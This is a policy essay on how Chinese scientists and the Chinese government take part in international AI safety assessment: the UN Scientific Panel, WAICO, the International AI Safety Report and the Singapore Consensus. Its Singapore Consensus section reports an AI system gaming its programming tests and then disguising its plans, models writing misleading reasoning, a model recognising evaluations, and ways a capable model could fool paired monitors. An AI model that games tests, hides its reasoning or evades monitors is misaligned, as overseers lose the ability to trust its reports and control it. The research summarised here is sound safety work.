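Defenders can also argue that an assessment needs authors who understand the evidence, whether or not they represent the field. Polling researchers will not change whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and a panel chosen to mirror opinion might judge the experiments less well. This argument is strong where the evidence is good but weaker where there is little of it, as with loss of control. Authors then have to decide how much weight to give a few laboratory results, and a group that already shares a worry may be biased in the same direction without noticing.

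The argument is even weaker for a research agenda, because ranking problems involves judgements about which harms matter most, and technical competence does not settle those. The argument also does not justify citing the documents as proof that Chinese and Western scientists agree. That claim is about what a population of scientists believes, so it needs a representative sample, however good the authors are.

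### Evidence that would decide the question

An anonymous survey of AI researchers at Chinese institutions would best test this view. It should sample researchers who have published at major conferences, with a matching sample in the West. Besides extinction, it should ask about concrete matters, such as whether current tests can miss dangerous abilities and what a developer should show before release. If the signatories speak for their field, the two samples should give similar answers to most questions. A wide gap between the Chinese sample and the Chinese signatories would support the view that the signatories speak for few.

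Politics would complicate the results, because Chinese researchers tend to avoid contradicting the Party in public and may be careful even in an anonymous survey. Repeating the questions over time would help show how closely answers follow the official line, which has been changing. *AI armageddon looks different from China* (Thorbecke) reports that the state security minister's September 2026 essay on the dangers of AI did not mention human extinction. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that two months later the Party journal Qiushi published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. If researchers' answers shifted sharply after such an article while the technical evidence stayed the same, the survey would be measuring deference to the Party as well as belief.

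Chinese companies' conduct would be harder to fake than a signature on a statement. If they keep paying for outside tests and hold back models that do badly, concern about AI risk has spread well beyond the people who sign statements. If they stop once a test threatens to delay a release, the sceptics will have the stronger case, regardless of who signs the next statement.

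## Beijing's view that the assessment belongs at the United Nations

The Chinese government holds that the United Nations has the right to describe the dangers of AI on behalf of the whole world. Who has that right is not the first question for either the signatories or their critics. Chinese officials have often said since 2023 that AI governance belongs at the UN, but they have said much less about scientific assessment. Their view of assessment shows mainly in their support for the UN Scientific Panel and their complaints about other forums.

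### The position in Beijing's documents

Xi Jinping announced China's basic position in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and a greater voice for developing countries. The ministry opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and supported talks at the UN on "an international institution to govern AI". China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within days, with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

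The Initiative does not propose a panel of scientists. Its most specific reference to assessment is to a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, which is closer to an evaluation than to a review of research. It also urges countries to "conduct risk assessments", without saying who should conduct them or whether the results should be shared.

China declared its support for a scientific body in July 2025, after UN members had agreed to create one. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the UN "the main channel" and backs the early operation of both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new forum for governments. It gives both bodies the same purpose, to help countries discuss governance, and does not separate finding facts from negotiating over them. The plan also proposes "mutual recognition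 platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results for particular systems.

Chinese diplomats have since repeated the position more sharply. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) welcomed the Panel and warned that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) asked a group of friendly states to help advance the Panel and the Dialogue so that AI would not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy".

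### Equality, representation and distrust

Ma's first principle was sovereign equality, meaning that every country should contribute to decisions about AI and share in the benefits. There is a serious case for applying this to assessment, because AI risks cross borders. If a few governments choose the experts who assess those risks, other countries may later face rules based on an assessment they had no part in writing.

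Most of those countries cannot check the description for themselves. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report, cites World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said many countries also lack the capacity to test models built by others.

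Chinese officials also distrust Western governments and companies that combine warnings about AI with measures against China. Ma objected to "overstretching of the national security concept" and to AI as "an instrument of hegemony". In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development in an essay. According to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the same essay called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook".

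Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" serve no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* has "spreading threat narratives" in place of "fear-mongering". "Fear-mongering" sounds like a dismissal of AI risk, while "threat narratives" could equally refer to Amodei's claims about China. Guo does not mention the UN or who should assess the risks in either version. His reply is evidence that Beijing distrusts Amodei's motives, but not that it prefers a particular assessor.

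### Which reasons apply to science

These are arguments about rule-making, and some apply to science better than others. Equal standing makes sense for rules because states have to live under them, but it has no bearing on whether an experimental result is correct.

But authors also choose which questions to study, and that choice depends partly on whom they answer to. Before the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means the training, equipment and expertise that allow a country to develop, use and govern AI. An assessment that answered to all governments would therefore probably give more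 space to unequal access and less to loss of control than one that AI researchers designed for themselves.

The demand that developing countries have a voice has the most direct scientific value. Researchers in rich countries may know little about how a chatbot performs in a language with few speakers online, or how a hospital with one computer technician would cope with a cyberattack. Experts from developing countries can supply evidence that an assessment would otherwise lack. But this is a reason to choose authors from more countries, which a British-commissioned report could do just as well as a UN panel.

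Distrust can affect whether people believe an assessment, even if its findings are correct. A Chinese official has some reason to be wary of a review that a rival's ally commissioned, but the official complaints are mostly about other things. The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. China's delegation to the UN (2025) was speaking about cyberspace when it rejected rules that one side sets for others. Lim likewise says Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set standards. None of these complaints mentions the Report.

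### What China did in New York

China negotiated the Panel's terms together with the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The talks took eight months, and in its closing statement the Group of 77 (2025) named capacity-building "first and foremost" among its priorities. It had also asked for a meaningful part in nominating experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework". The European Union put more weight on the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

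Two of the bloc's requests directly concern assessment. A say in nominations gives governments influence over who reviews the evidence, and a strong intergovernmental framework could give them influence over the review itself. The statement represents the whole bloc's position, so it does not show how hard Beijing pushed for either request.

China joined the consensus on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. In February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the panel's members, which the Assembly approved by 117 to 2 with two abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* identifies only the states that voted against the appointments or abstained. China is not among them and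 its bloc supported the appointments, so it almost certainly voted in favour.

In that debate, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development in its methods and results. The British representative focused instead on procedure, asking the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

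The Group of 77 (2026) also wanted the Panel to give impartial advice "aimed at ensuring fair, equitable, enabling, and inclusive access to AI". That goes beyond assessment, because it sets a goal before the experts have looked at the evidence. The Panel's co-chairs, however, declined to make policy recommendations when they presented the preliminary report in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence.

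It is less certain whom Beijing put forward. The Republic (2026), which carried AP's report, identifies the two Chinese members as Song Haitao, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. States could propose candidates, since Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee, but the Secretary-General made the final recommendation and members serve in a personal capacity. The presence of Song and Wang on the Panel therefore does not prove that the Chinese government chose them.

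### Geneva and Bridgetown

China's most visible step in Geneva that July was a testing initiative launched by the government institute CAICT at the AI for Good summit, which a UN agency held in the same week as the Dialogue. The initiative invited organisations worldwide to pool their means of evaluating large models. Tanner and colleagues summarise the American and European statements to the Dialogue but not a Chinese one. They add that more than one participant in a later expert discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Giving those governments a say is the benefit Beijing claims for the UN.

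The special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026 dealt more directly with risk. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister convened it to discuss Guterres's proposal for a common framework for managing AI risks, which countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Three days beforehand, Global Issues reported that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected, but it mentioned no Chinese minister or official position. If only experts went, China's part in this UN meeting resembled its part in the Report.

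### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created an organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

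So far WAICO claims no role in scientific assessment. RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. Ma hoped that WAICO and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other, but did not connect WAICO with the Scientific Panel. But an organisation that sets standards needs evidence about risk, so WAICO could come to want its own experts or adopt the Panel's findings.

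In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), a journalist asked about the division of labour. Lin replied that China was committed to global AI governance "under the UN framework" and would work for WAICO's early operation, but he did not explain which body would do what. He also announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers are useful, but they would do little to establish how dangerous frontier AI is.

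### Hedging or complementarity

Beijing supports placing the assessment at the UN, and Chinese contributors also work on a report that the British government commissioned. Yao, Zhang and Ng contribute as individuals, but China officially nominated a member of the Report's Expert Advisory Panel.

On one reading, China is hedging. It keeps a place in every forum because it does not know which will matter. This lets it see and influence drafts while giving up little, since the Report binds no one. WAICO is the best evidence for this reading. A government that wanted one main channel for AI governance would have less reason to found a separate organisation, and Lin's answer was compatible with favouring either. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The American vote against the Panel also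 made supporting the UN an easy way for Beijing to look like the more cooperative power.

Beijing may instead see the forums as complementary, with specialists reviewing the evidence in one and all governments considering it in another. The official texts support this reading more than the slogans suggest. A "main channel" need not be the only one, and the Action Plan encourages think tanks and international forums to set up their own platforms for researchers, developers and officials. The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it can also use the Report's work.

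Beijing's conduct on assessment fits the second reading somewhat better. CAICT staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore text, which researchers drafted after the UN Panel had begun work. Beijing evidently did not see the panel as a reason to keep state institutes out of other forums. Hedging is the more convincing explanation for its conduct on standards and rules, where WAICO overlaps with the UN's ambitions.

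China's nomination for the Report is weaker evidence of either complementarity or hedging than it first appears, because the 2026 edition came out nine days before the UN Panel had any members, so Beijing was not yet choosing between two working bodies. If China also nominates someone for the next edition, that will strengthen the case for complementarity. If it declines and directs its experts to the Panel, or gives WAICO its own scientific body, hedging will be the better description.

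## What Chinese experts do in the International AI Safety Report

China nominated one Chinese scientist, who can comment on drafts that other people write. Bengio, not the Chinese government, chose the three other people at Chinese institutions who work on the Report. Each person's influence depends on when they see the text and who can reject their suggestions.

### How a draft becomes the Report

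The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, sets out the basic rules. As chair, Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers and makes the final decision on the report's scope, the make-up of the writing group and the wording. Governments choose only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and no government can block a sentence as it could in the IPCC.

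For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a process with four stages:

1. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the text, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on a combined draft.
4. The writers and Bengio consider the comments and use those they think appropriate.

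Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila run the process as the Report's secretariat. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat also collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Suggestions from China's nominee therefore pass through an office that includes British government employees.

The panel should meet at least twice for each edition, with Bengio as chair. In his foreword to the interim edition of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the panel's members for helping to set the scope and later commenting on the full draft. Helping to set the scope probably matters more, because a member who wants a new chapter has to ask before the writers have done most of their work. Comments on a near-final draft can change little beyond the wording.

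### What happens when people disagree

The procedures cover disagreement within the panel as well as disputes in the wider field, which the writers are asked to explain. When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

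The procedures let only panel members put a dissent on the record. Zeng Yi, China's nominee, could therefore do so, but Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Kwan Yee Ng could not. If one of these three objected to a passage, they would have to persuade Bengio, accept the text or ask him to remove their name.

Only one member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right in the interim edition. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever society did. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, and to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before developers build a system.

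Zeng recorded no dissent, and neither did the American nominee, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. That doesn't show that they agreed with every sentence. Either man may have secured the changes he wanted beforehand, or may not have wanted to object in print as his country's nominee.

Neither of the later editions lists a section for differing views in its table of contents, although a dissent could still appear in a footnote. It is unclear whether the rule on dissent still applied in 2026, because the 2024 procedures covered only the interim and January 2025 editions and called for a review before any further edition. By July 2025, the British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* listed only one update to the documents, a new list of panel members.

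### What each place allows

Zeng has represented China on the panel since the interim edition. The 2026 edition names China but not its nominee, so the best evidence that he kept the seat is the British government's July 2025 list of panel members. His is the only one of the four places that the Chinese government fills. He can comment on the scope and the drafts but cannot insist on a change. He could also dissent publicly, at least until 2025.

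A panel member may also pass on other people's opinions. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe described himself as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts. Zeng may have collected comments from Chinese colleagues or ministries, but the published editions do not show whether he did. The review included the Chinese government's view if he passed on comments from officials, but only the view of one scientist whom the government found acceptable if he wrote for himself.

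Yao and Zhang have been senior advisers to all three editions. Under the procedures, senior advisers give the writers "direction, advice, and support", a broader task than the panel's feedback on drafts. In the 2026 process, however, the advisers commented on the combined draft at the same stage as the panel. Both men stayed when the number of senior advisers fell from 32 to 24 between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Bengio evidently wanted them there, whether for their advice or for the international standing their names give the Report, but it is unclear from their titles how much advice either man gave.

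Ng works most directly on the text, as a writer for all three editions. The lists of contributors do not match writers with chapters, so readers cannot tell which passages she worked on. In the interim edition she was one of 16 writers, with a single lead writer above her. By 2026 there were 33 writers, nine of whom had the title of lead writer, chapter lead or core writer. Ng was one of the other 24.

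Neither Ng nor anyone else at a Chinese institution helped write the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which covered technical safeguards, but Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to it. In the January 2025 edition, the secretariat thanks Ng's employer, Concordia AI, for its support, comments and feedback.

### The Chinese share of each edition

The table counts people and companies from mainland China, using the contributor lists in each edition.

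| Role | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel | 1 of 32 | 1 of 33 | 1 of 32 |
| Writers, including lead writers | 1 of 16 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Senior advisers | 2 of 26 | 2 of 32 | 2 of 24 |
| Company reviewers | None | 1 of 14 | 0 of 18 |

If Zeng kept his seat, the same four people fill every Chinese place for individuals in all three editions. The number of writers doubled, but none of the new writers is from mainland China. A count that included Hong Kong would show a decline, because Leila Khalatbari and Pascale Fung are not on the 2026 list. Khalatbari, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was a writer for the first two editions. Fung, who was at the same university before she moved to the American company Meta, was a senior adviser.

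Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. He then asked them for evidence, because they had driven most of the recent progress and did research on reducing the risks. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 14 that reviewed the next edition. By 2026 it was no longer a reviewer, and OpenAI and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, had joined. The acknowledgements do not show whether Zhipu declined or never received a draft.

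This may be the most serious loss between the editions. Academics can judge published experiments as well as companies can, but a developer knows how it tests its own models and can correct mistakes about its practices. Few Chinese developers publish their safety tests, so the report's writers have few other ways to learn about them.

### The American absence in 2026

The United States had a nominee for both of the first two editions. By July 2025, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, had replaced Khan on the member list. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues left the United States off their list of countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of nominating nations as 29, down from 30, and no other country had dropped out.

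The American departure probably came late. The October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still described a panel with representatives of 30 countries, and the November update gives the same figure. If the figure was current, the United States still had a nominee while the team was preparing the 2026 edition, and that person may have commented on a draft. But the writers may have carried the number over from the previous edition without checking it.

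When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. No American official appears to have publicly given a reason. Later that month, the United States voted against the UN panel's members, which suggests a wider dislike of international bodies on AI. But the Report is not a UN body, and American officials may have had different reasons for each decision.

The withdrawal hardly affected the role of American scientists and companies. Nine of the 33 writers in 2026 work at American universities, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. China, by contrast, had a government nominee on the panel but only one writer and no company among the reviewers. The list of nominating governments is therefore a poor guide to the two countries' scientific contributions.

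### Contributing and endorsing

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support the creation of the Report without committing to accept its findings. Nominating an expert or commenting on a draft contributes to the Report but does not endorse it, and no stage of the published process asks governments or their nominees to accept the findings. Since October 2025, the contributor lists have included a statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

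The disclaimer in the first two editions stated that the text did not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The November 2025 update and the 2026 edition state only that the text "does not necessarily represent" those views, which leaves open the possibility that some contributors agree with all of it.

Publicity for the Report blurs the distinction and could easily lead readers to conclude that China had approved the findings. The UK government described the research as "supported by over 30 nations" in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, its press release launching the interim edition. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the 2026 edition as "backed by" the panel.

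According to the British government's July 2025 member list, panel members' duties include sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, as well as giving technical feedback. This is the closest the published rules come to endorsement, since a scientist could hardly promote findings he rejected. But the duty falls on the nominee, and a government can let its nominee promote the report without accepting the report itself.

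China has a seat on the panel and the United States does not, but this does not show whether either government accepts the science. Each government decided whether to be associated with the Report, and could have done so for diplomatic reasons without reading it.

### Looking for Chinese influence on the text

Zeng has made the clearest public claim that a Chinese contributor changed the Report. In the May 2024 press release, he said he was glad to see his major suggestions incorporated "at different levels from the beginning to the final version". He did not describe the suggestions or identify a passage they changed, and the release promoted the edition. He also praised the edition's long-term vision and its focus on risks and possible solutions. Yao, in a single sentence in the same release, called the edition "timely and authoritative". The release has no comment from Zhang or Ng.

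Zeng's claim seems to conflict with the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), where officials state that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the January 2025 edition. Zeng was speaking about the interim edition, but the panel had much the same role in both. The two statements are compatible if the officials meant that no government could dictate the text, and if Zeng's suggestions were his own. Nobody outside the process can check either condition without seeing the suggestions.

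In Ireland's case, Seoighe's complaint about the negative tone is public, so a reader can compare it with the next edition, from January 2025, which is impossible with Zeng's suggestions. The introduction to that edition has a new statement that AI has many potential benefits and that, in most applications, it helps people and organisations to be more effective. Other reviewers may have asked for the same thing, so this doesn't prove that Seoighe caused the change.

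A change in the Report's scope gives some indirect evidence that Chinese influence is limited. The 2025 edition has a section on the global divide in AI research and development, a subject close to the capacity-building that China and the Group of 77 press for at the UN. The 2026 edition has no such section. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work. If Beijing could steer the Report, it would have had an obvious reason to protect this section. But China's nominee may never have tried to keep it, since Beijing might prefer that the UN handle the subject.

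The published editions, procedures and press statements do not show that Zeng, Yao, Zhang or Ng influenced the wording of any sentence in the report. The four may still have had considerable influence, since most of what advisers and writers do is not publicly documented.

The secretariat could answer much of the question because it collates the panel's comments. If it published each comment with the member's name and the writers' reply, readers could see what Zeng asked for and whether he got it. Publishing the senior advisers' comments would show the same for Yao and Zhang, and a list of who drafted each section would help show what Ng contributed. Publishing the drafts from before and after the review would also help, because a comment may lead to a different change from the one its author wanted.

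Even these records would miss anything the writers left out from the start because they expected a government to object. Publishing the comments could also make the review worse, because a nominee who knows that officials at home will read his comments may make fewer and more cautious ones. Removing the names would protect him, but readers could no longer tell which comments came from China. The secretariat might preserve some frankness by publishing the comments only after the next edition is out, but that would do little for a scientist who expects to work under the same government for decades.

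## Which technical problems come first: the Singapore Consensus

Chinese institutions play a larger part in writing the Singapore Consensus than the Report. One of the three lead writers of the 2026 edition works at Concordia AI, and five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. Contributors can support a research agenda for different reasons. One may want better tests of AI agents because she fears a loss of control, while another wants them because his customers will not buy an agent they cannot trust. The agenda is therefore better evidence of which problems contributors think are worth solving than of how dangerous they think AI is.

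### How the text is made

An eight-member planning committee wrote a consultation draft, and participants in the first meeting, in April 2025, commented on it in writing and in person. The draft went through several rounds of changes, and Singapore AISI published the result 12 days after the meeting.

The draft drew on the January 2025 edition of the Report and on 13 existing sets of research priorities. Five come from organisations, all British or American: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the American standards agency NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute. The others are listed under individual researchers' names. A Chinese institution with different priorities would probably have had to raise them as comments on a draft whose structure was already set.

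The 2026 edition updates the 2025 text and keeps most of its structure. The writers sent a draft to the steering committee and everyone at the second meeting, and again revised it several times before publication.

"Consensus" has no formal meaning in this process. The writers describe no vote in either year and no way for a participant to record a dissent. Casper and Mindermann say only that they tried to gather "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The writers listed a problem if they judged, after hearing comments, that it had wide support. According to Singapore AISI, the hosts had also announced in 2025 that they aimed to "demonstrate substantial consensus". That aim gave the writers a reason to leave out anything participants disagreed about.

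Casper and Mindermann found a high level of agreement overall, but they write in their conclusion that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize the research objectives." They do not say who disagreed or about which objectives, so a reader cannot tell whether the disagreement was along national lines.

### Chinese institutions in the two editions

The table counts everyone whose listed affiliation is an institution based in mainland China. It leaves out the 2026 secretariat, which has no equivalent in the 2025 list. A count by surname would miss Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI and wrongly add many people who work in Singapore.

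| Institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 8 | 3 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2 | 5 |
| Concordia AI | 2 | 3 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1 | 0 |
| CAICT | 0 | 2 |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (Andrew Yao) | 0 | 1 |
| Fudan University | 0 | 1 |
| Zhejiang University | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI | 0 | 5 (one each) |
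| **Total** | **15 of 113** | **21 of 115** |

The Chinese share rose from 13% in 2025 to 18% in 2026, and the range of Chinese institutions grew even more. Five took part in 2025, and more than half of their participants came from Tsinghua. Twelve took part in 2026, including five companies and a government institute. Chinese institutions also gained senior positions. In 2025 they held two of the eight seats on the planning committee and none of the five writing coordinator positions. In 2026 they held five of 14 committee seats and two of seven coordinator positions.

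Neither list shows who contributed to which passage, so readers cannot tell whether any of the companies changed the text. No American federal agency is on either list, while government bodies from Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea are on both. By 2026, a Chinese state institute was also contributing to the research priorities.

### Measuring risk before release

The agenda's first area is risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be so that a developer or regulator can decide what to do about a system.

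One open problem is estimating the worst a model could do. Tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour, so the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that an update had made its model GPT-4o so sycophantic that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Researchers can raise the lower bound by testing a version that has not been trained to refuse, giving the model tools, or slightly altering its internal parameters. No established method gives a reliable upper bound.

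A second problem with outside testing is that neither the developer nor the evaluator wants to show the other everything. A developer that hands over a model's parameters risks having them stolen, while an evaluator that hands over the test questions risks the developer training the model to pass them. Researchers want a double-blind arrangement in which the evaluator never sees the parameters and the developer never sees the questions. Casper and Mindermann think such systems are possible in principle, but engineers still have to build efficient ones, and researchers have to establish how much access each kind of test requires. The same arrangement could help two governments check each other's models, since they would trust each other even less than a company trusts its auditor.

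### Building systems that behave as intended

The second area follows ordinary engineering practice. Designers specify what a system should do, build it, and then verify that it meets the specification.

Specification is difficult because a model may follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose. In one documented case, an AI system looked for flaws in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to disguise them and kept cheating. Developers could instead build systems that treat their users' goals as uncertain and try to learn them, but Casper and Mindermann point out that this does not settle what a person's true goals are when preferences are incomplete or easily influenced.

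Building safeguards that survive deliberate attack is another problem. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. Developers mostly respond with adversarial training, in which they collect or generate attacks and train the model to resist them. This makes attacks much harder but does not stop them. The agenda calls for larger-scale adversarial training and better algorithms.

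Verification could in principle provide stronger assurances. Engineers can estimate the probability that a jet engine will fail, and some researchers hope to do the same for certain behaviours of AI systems, or to prove that the code an AI system writes has particular properties. Current methods cannot provide such strong assurances for frontier AI.

### Control after deployment

The third area deals with systems in use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of problems. But the written reasoning may not be the real reason for the answer. In experiments where the correct option in a multiple-choice test was always "B", models chose "B" because of the pattern and then presented a logical argument for their choice. Researchers need ways to keep such reasoning honest and readable. Training models directly for this is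 hard, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write it whatever it goes on to do.

Human overseers will also struggle if AI systems become better than them at the work they supervise. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways for weaker systems, or people helped by them, to supervise stronger ones. Two strong models might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, or a trusted but less capable model might monitor an untrusted one. Researchers can also combine several controls and estimate the chance that at least one works. If two monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1%. Researchers most need to test that independence, because a capable model might look for an approach that fools both monitors.

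Casper and Mindermann are more cautious about this work than the 2025 writers were. They note that developers already use AI to supervise AI, although nobody has verified that the supervising systems are trustworthy. They also warn of "safetywashing", research presented as safety work that adds little safety. Better oversight could simply allow a company to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

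### What the writers added in 2026

The 2025 Singapore Consensus placed societal resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm from AI, last among the topics in its control area. The 2026 edition makes it a fourth area, having concluded from a growing number of incidents that prevention alone was not working. It cites an estimate that photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Because there were few such videos before, this percentage is a better measure of how fast they increased than of how many there are.

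Resilience research includes finding and repairing software flaws faster than attackers can use them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that a person who obtains dangerous instructions from a model cannot easily buy the materials. It also includes identity systems for AI agents, so that investigators can find out who runs an agent that causes damage online. Developers have not settled on common standards, and some popular agents ignore websites' existing rules for automated visitors. Casper and Mindermann also want measures of how far developers have automated their own research, which outsiders currently know little about.

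The Singapore Consensus now gives misuse more prominence than it did in 2025. It reports that new models increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. It therefore calls for harder tests of hacking ability and more "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without a model's help.

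They also pay more attention to models that recognise tests. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and found that the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Possible remedies include removing clues that reveal a test and monitoring the model for suspicious behaviour during the test. No one knows how well future models will recognise a carefully designed test.

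A companion report from the same edition covers AI agents. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and describes rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

### What the writers removed

Some of the material dropped between the editions was awkward for Chinese companies. The 2025 edition called for methods to prevent unwanted distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another company's system. American developers have accused Chinese competitors of doing this. The main 2026 text has no entry on unwanted distillation.

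The two editions also treat computer chips differently. The 2025 edition covered mechanisms built into chips that could block or halt a computing job if it failed an authentication check. The 2026 edition covers mechanisms that let a chip's user prove what is running on it, and stresses that these can protect trade secrets. A country that relies on a rival's chips has reason to prefer the second kind, because the first could let the rival block its computing jobs.

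However, this is weak evidence that Chinese contributors influenced the agenda. The writers shortened much of the text and also dropped entries that favour neither country, including one on editing particular behaviours inside a model and another on off-switches. They kept a call for research on monitoring the distribution of computing power, "both legal and illegal", though Chinese participants would have had as much reason to oppose that call as the passage on distillation. Without the drafts and comments, it is impossible to tell a concession from ordinary editing.

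### What Chinese and Western groups work on

If the priorities are shared in practice, Chinese and Western groups should publish on the same problems and funders should pay for that work. *The State of AI Safety in China*, published by Concordia AI in May 2024, has the best available count of Chinese work, an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month. It reports growing Chinese work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". All but the last of these have a close match in the 2025 Singapore Consensus, so Chinese groups were working on several of the listed problems before the agenda existed.

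More recent issues of Concordia AI's newsletter show the same pattern. *AI Safety in China #23* includes Chinese papers on safer models for designing proteins and on AI agents that copy themselves. *AI Safety in China #24* covers work on more realistic tests, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers papers on agent security and on the inner workings of models. Casper and Mindermann cite several papers by Pan Xudong, a contributor from Fudan University, on agents that copy themselves.

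But Concordia AI chose these examples, and its staff help write the Singapore agenda. It cares about frontier risks, so it is more likely to notice papers on them. Its count gives the number of papers but not the share on each problem, and there appears to be no Western count that uses the same definition.

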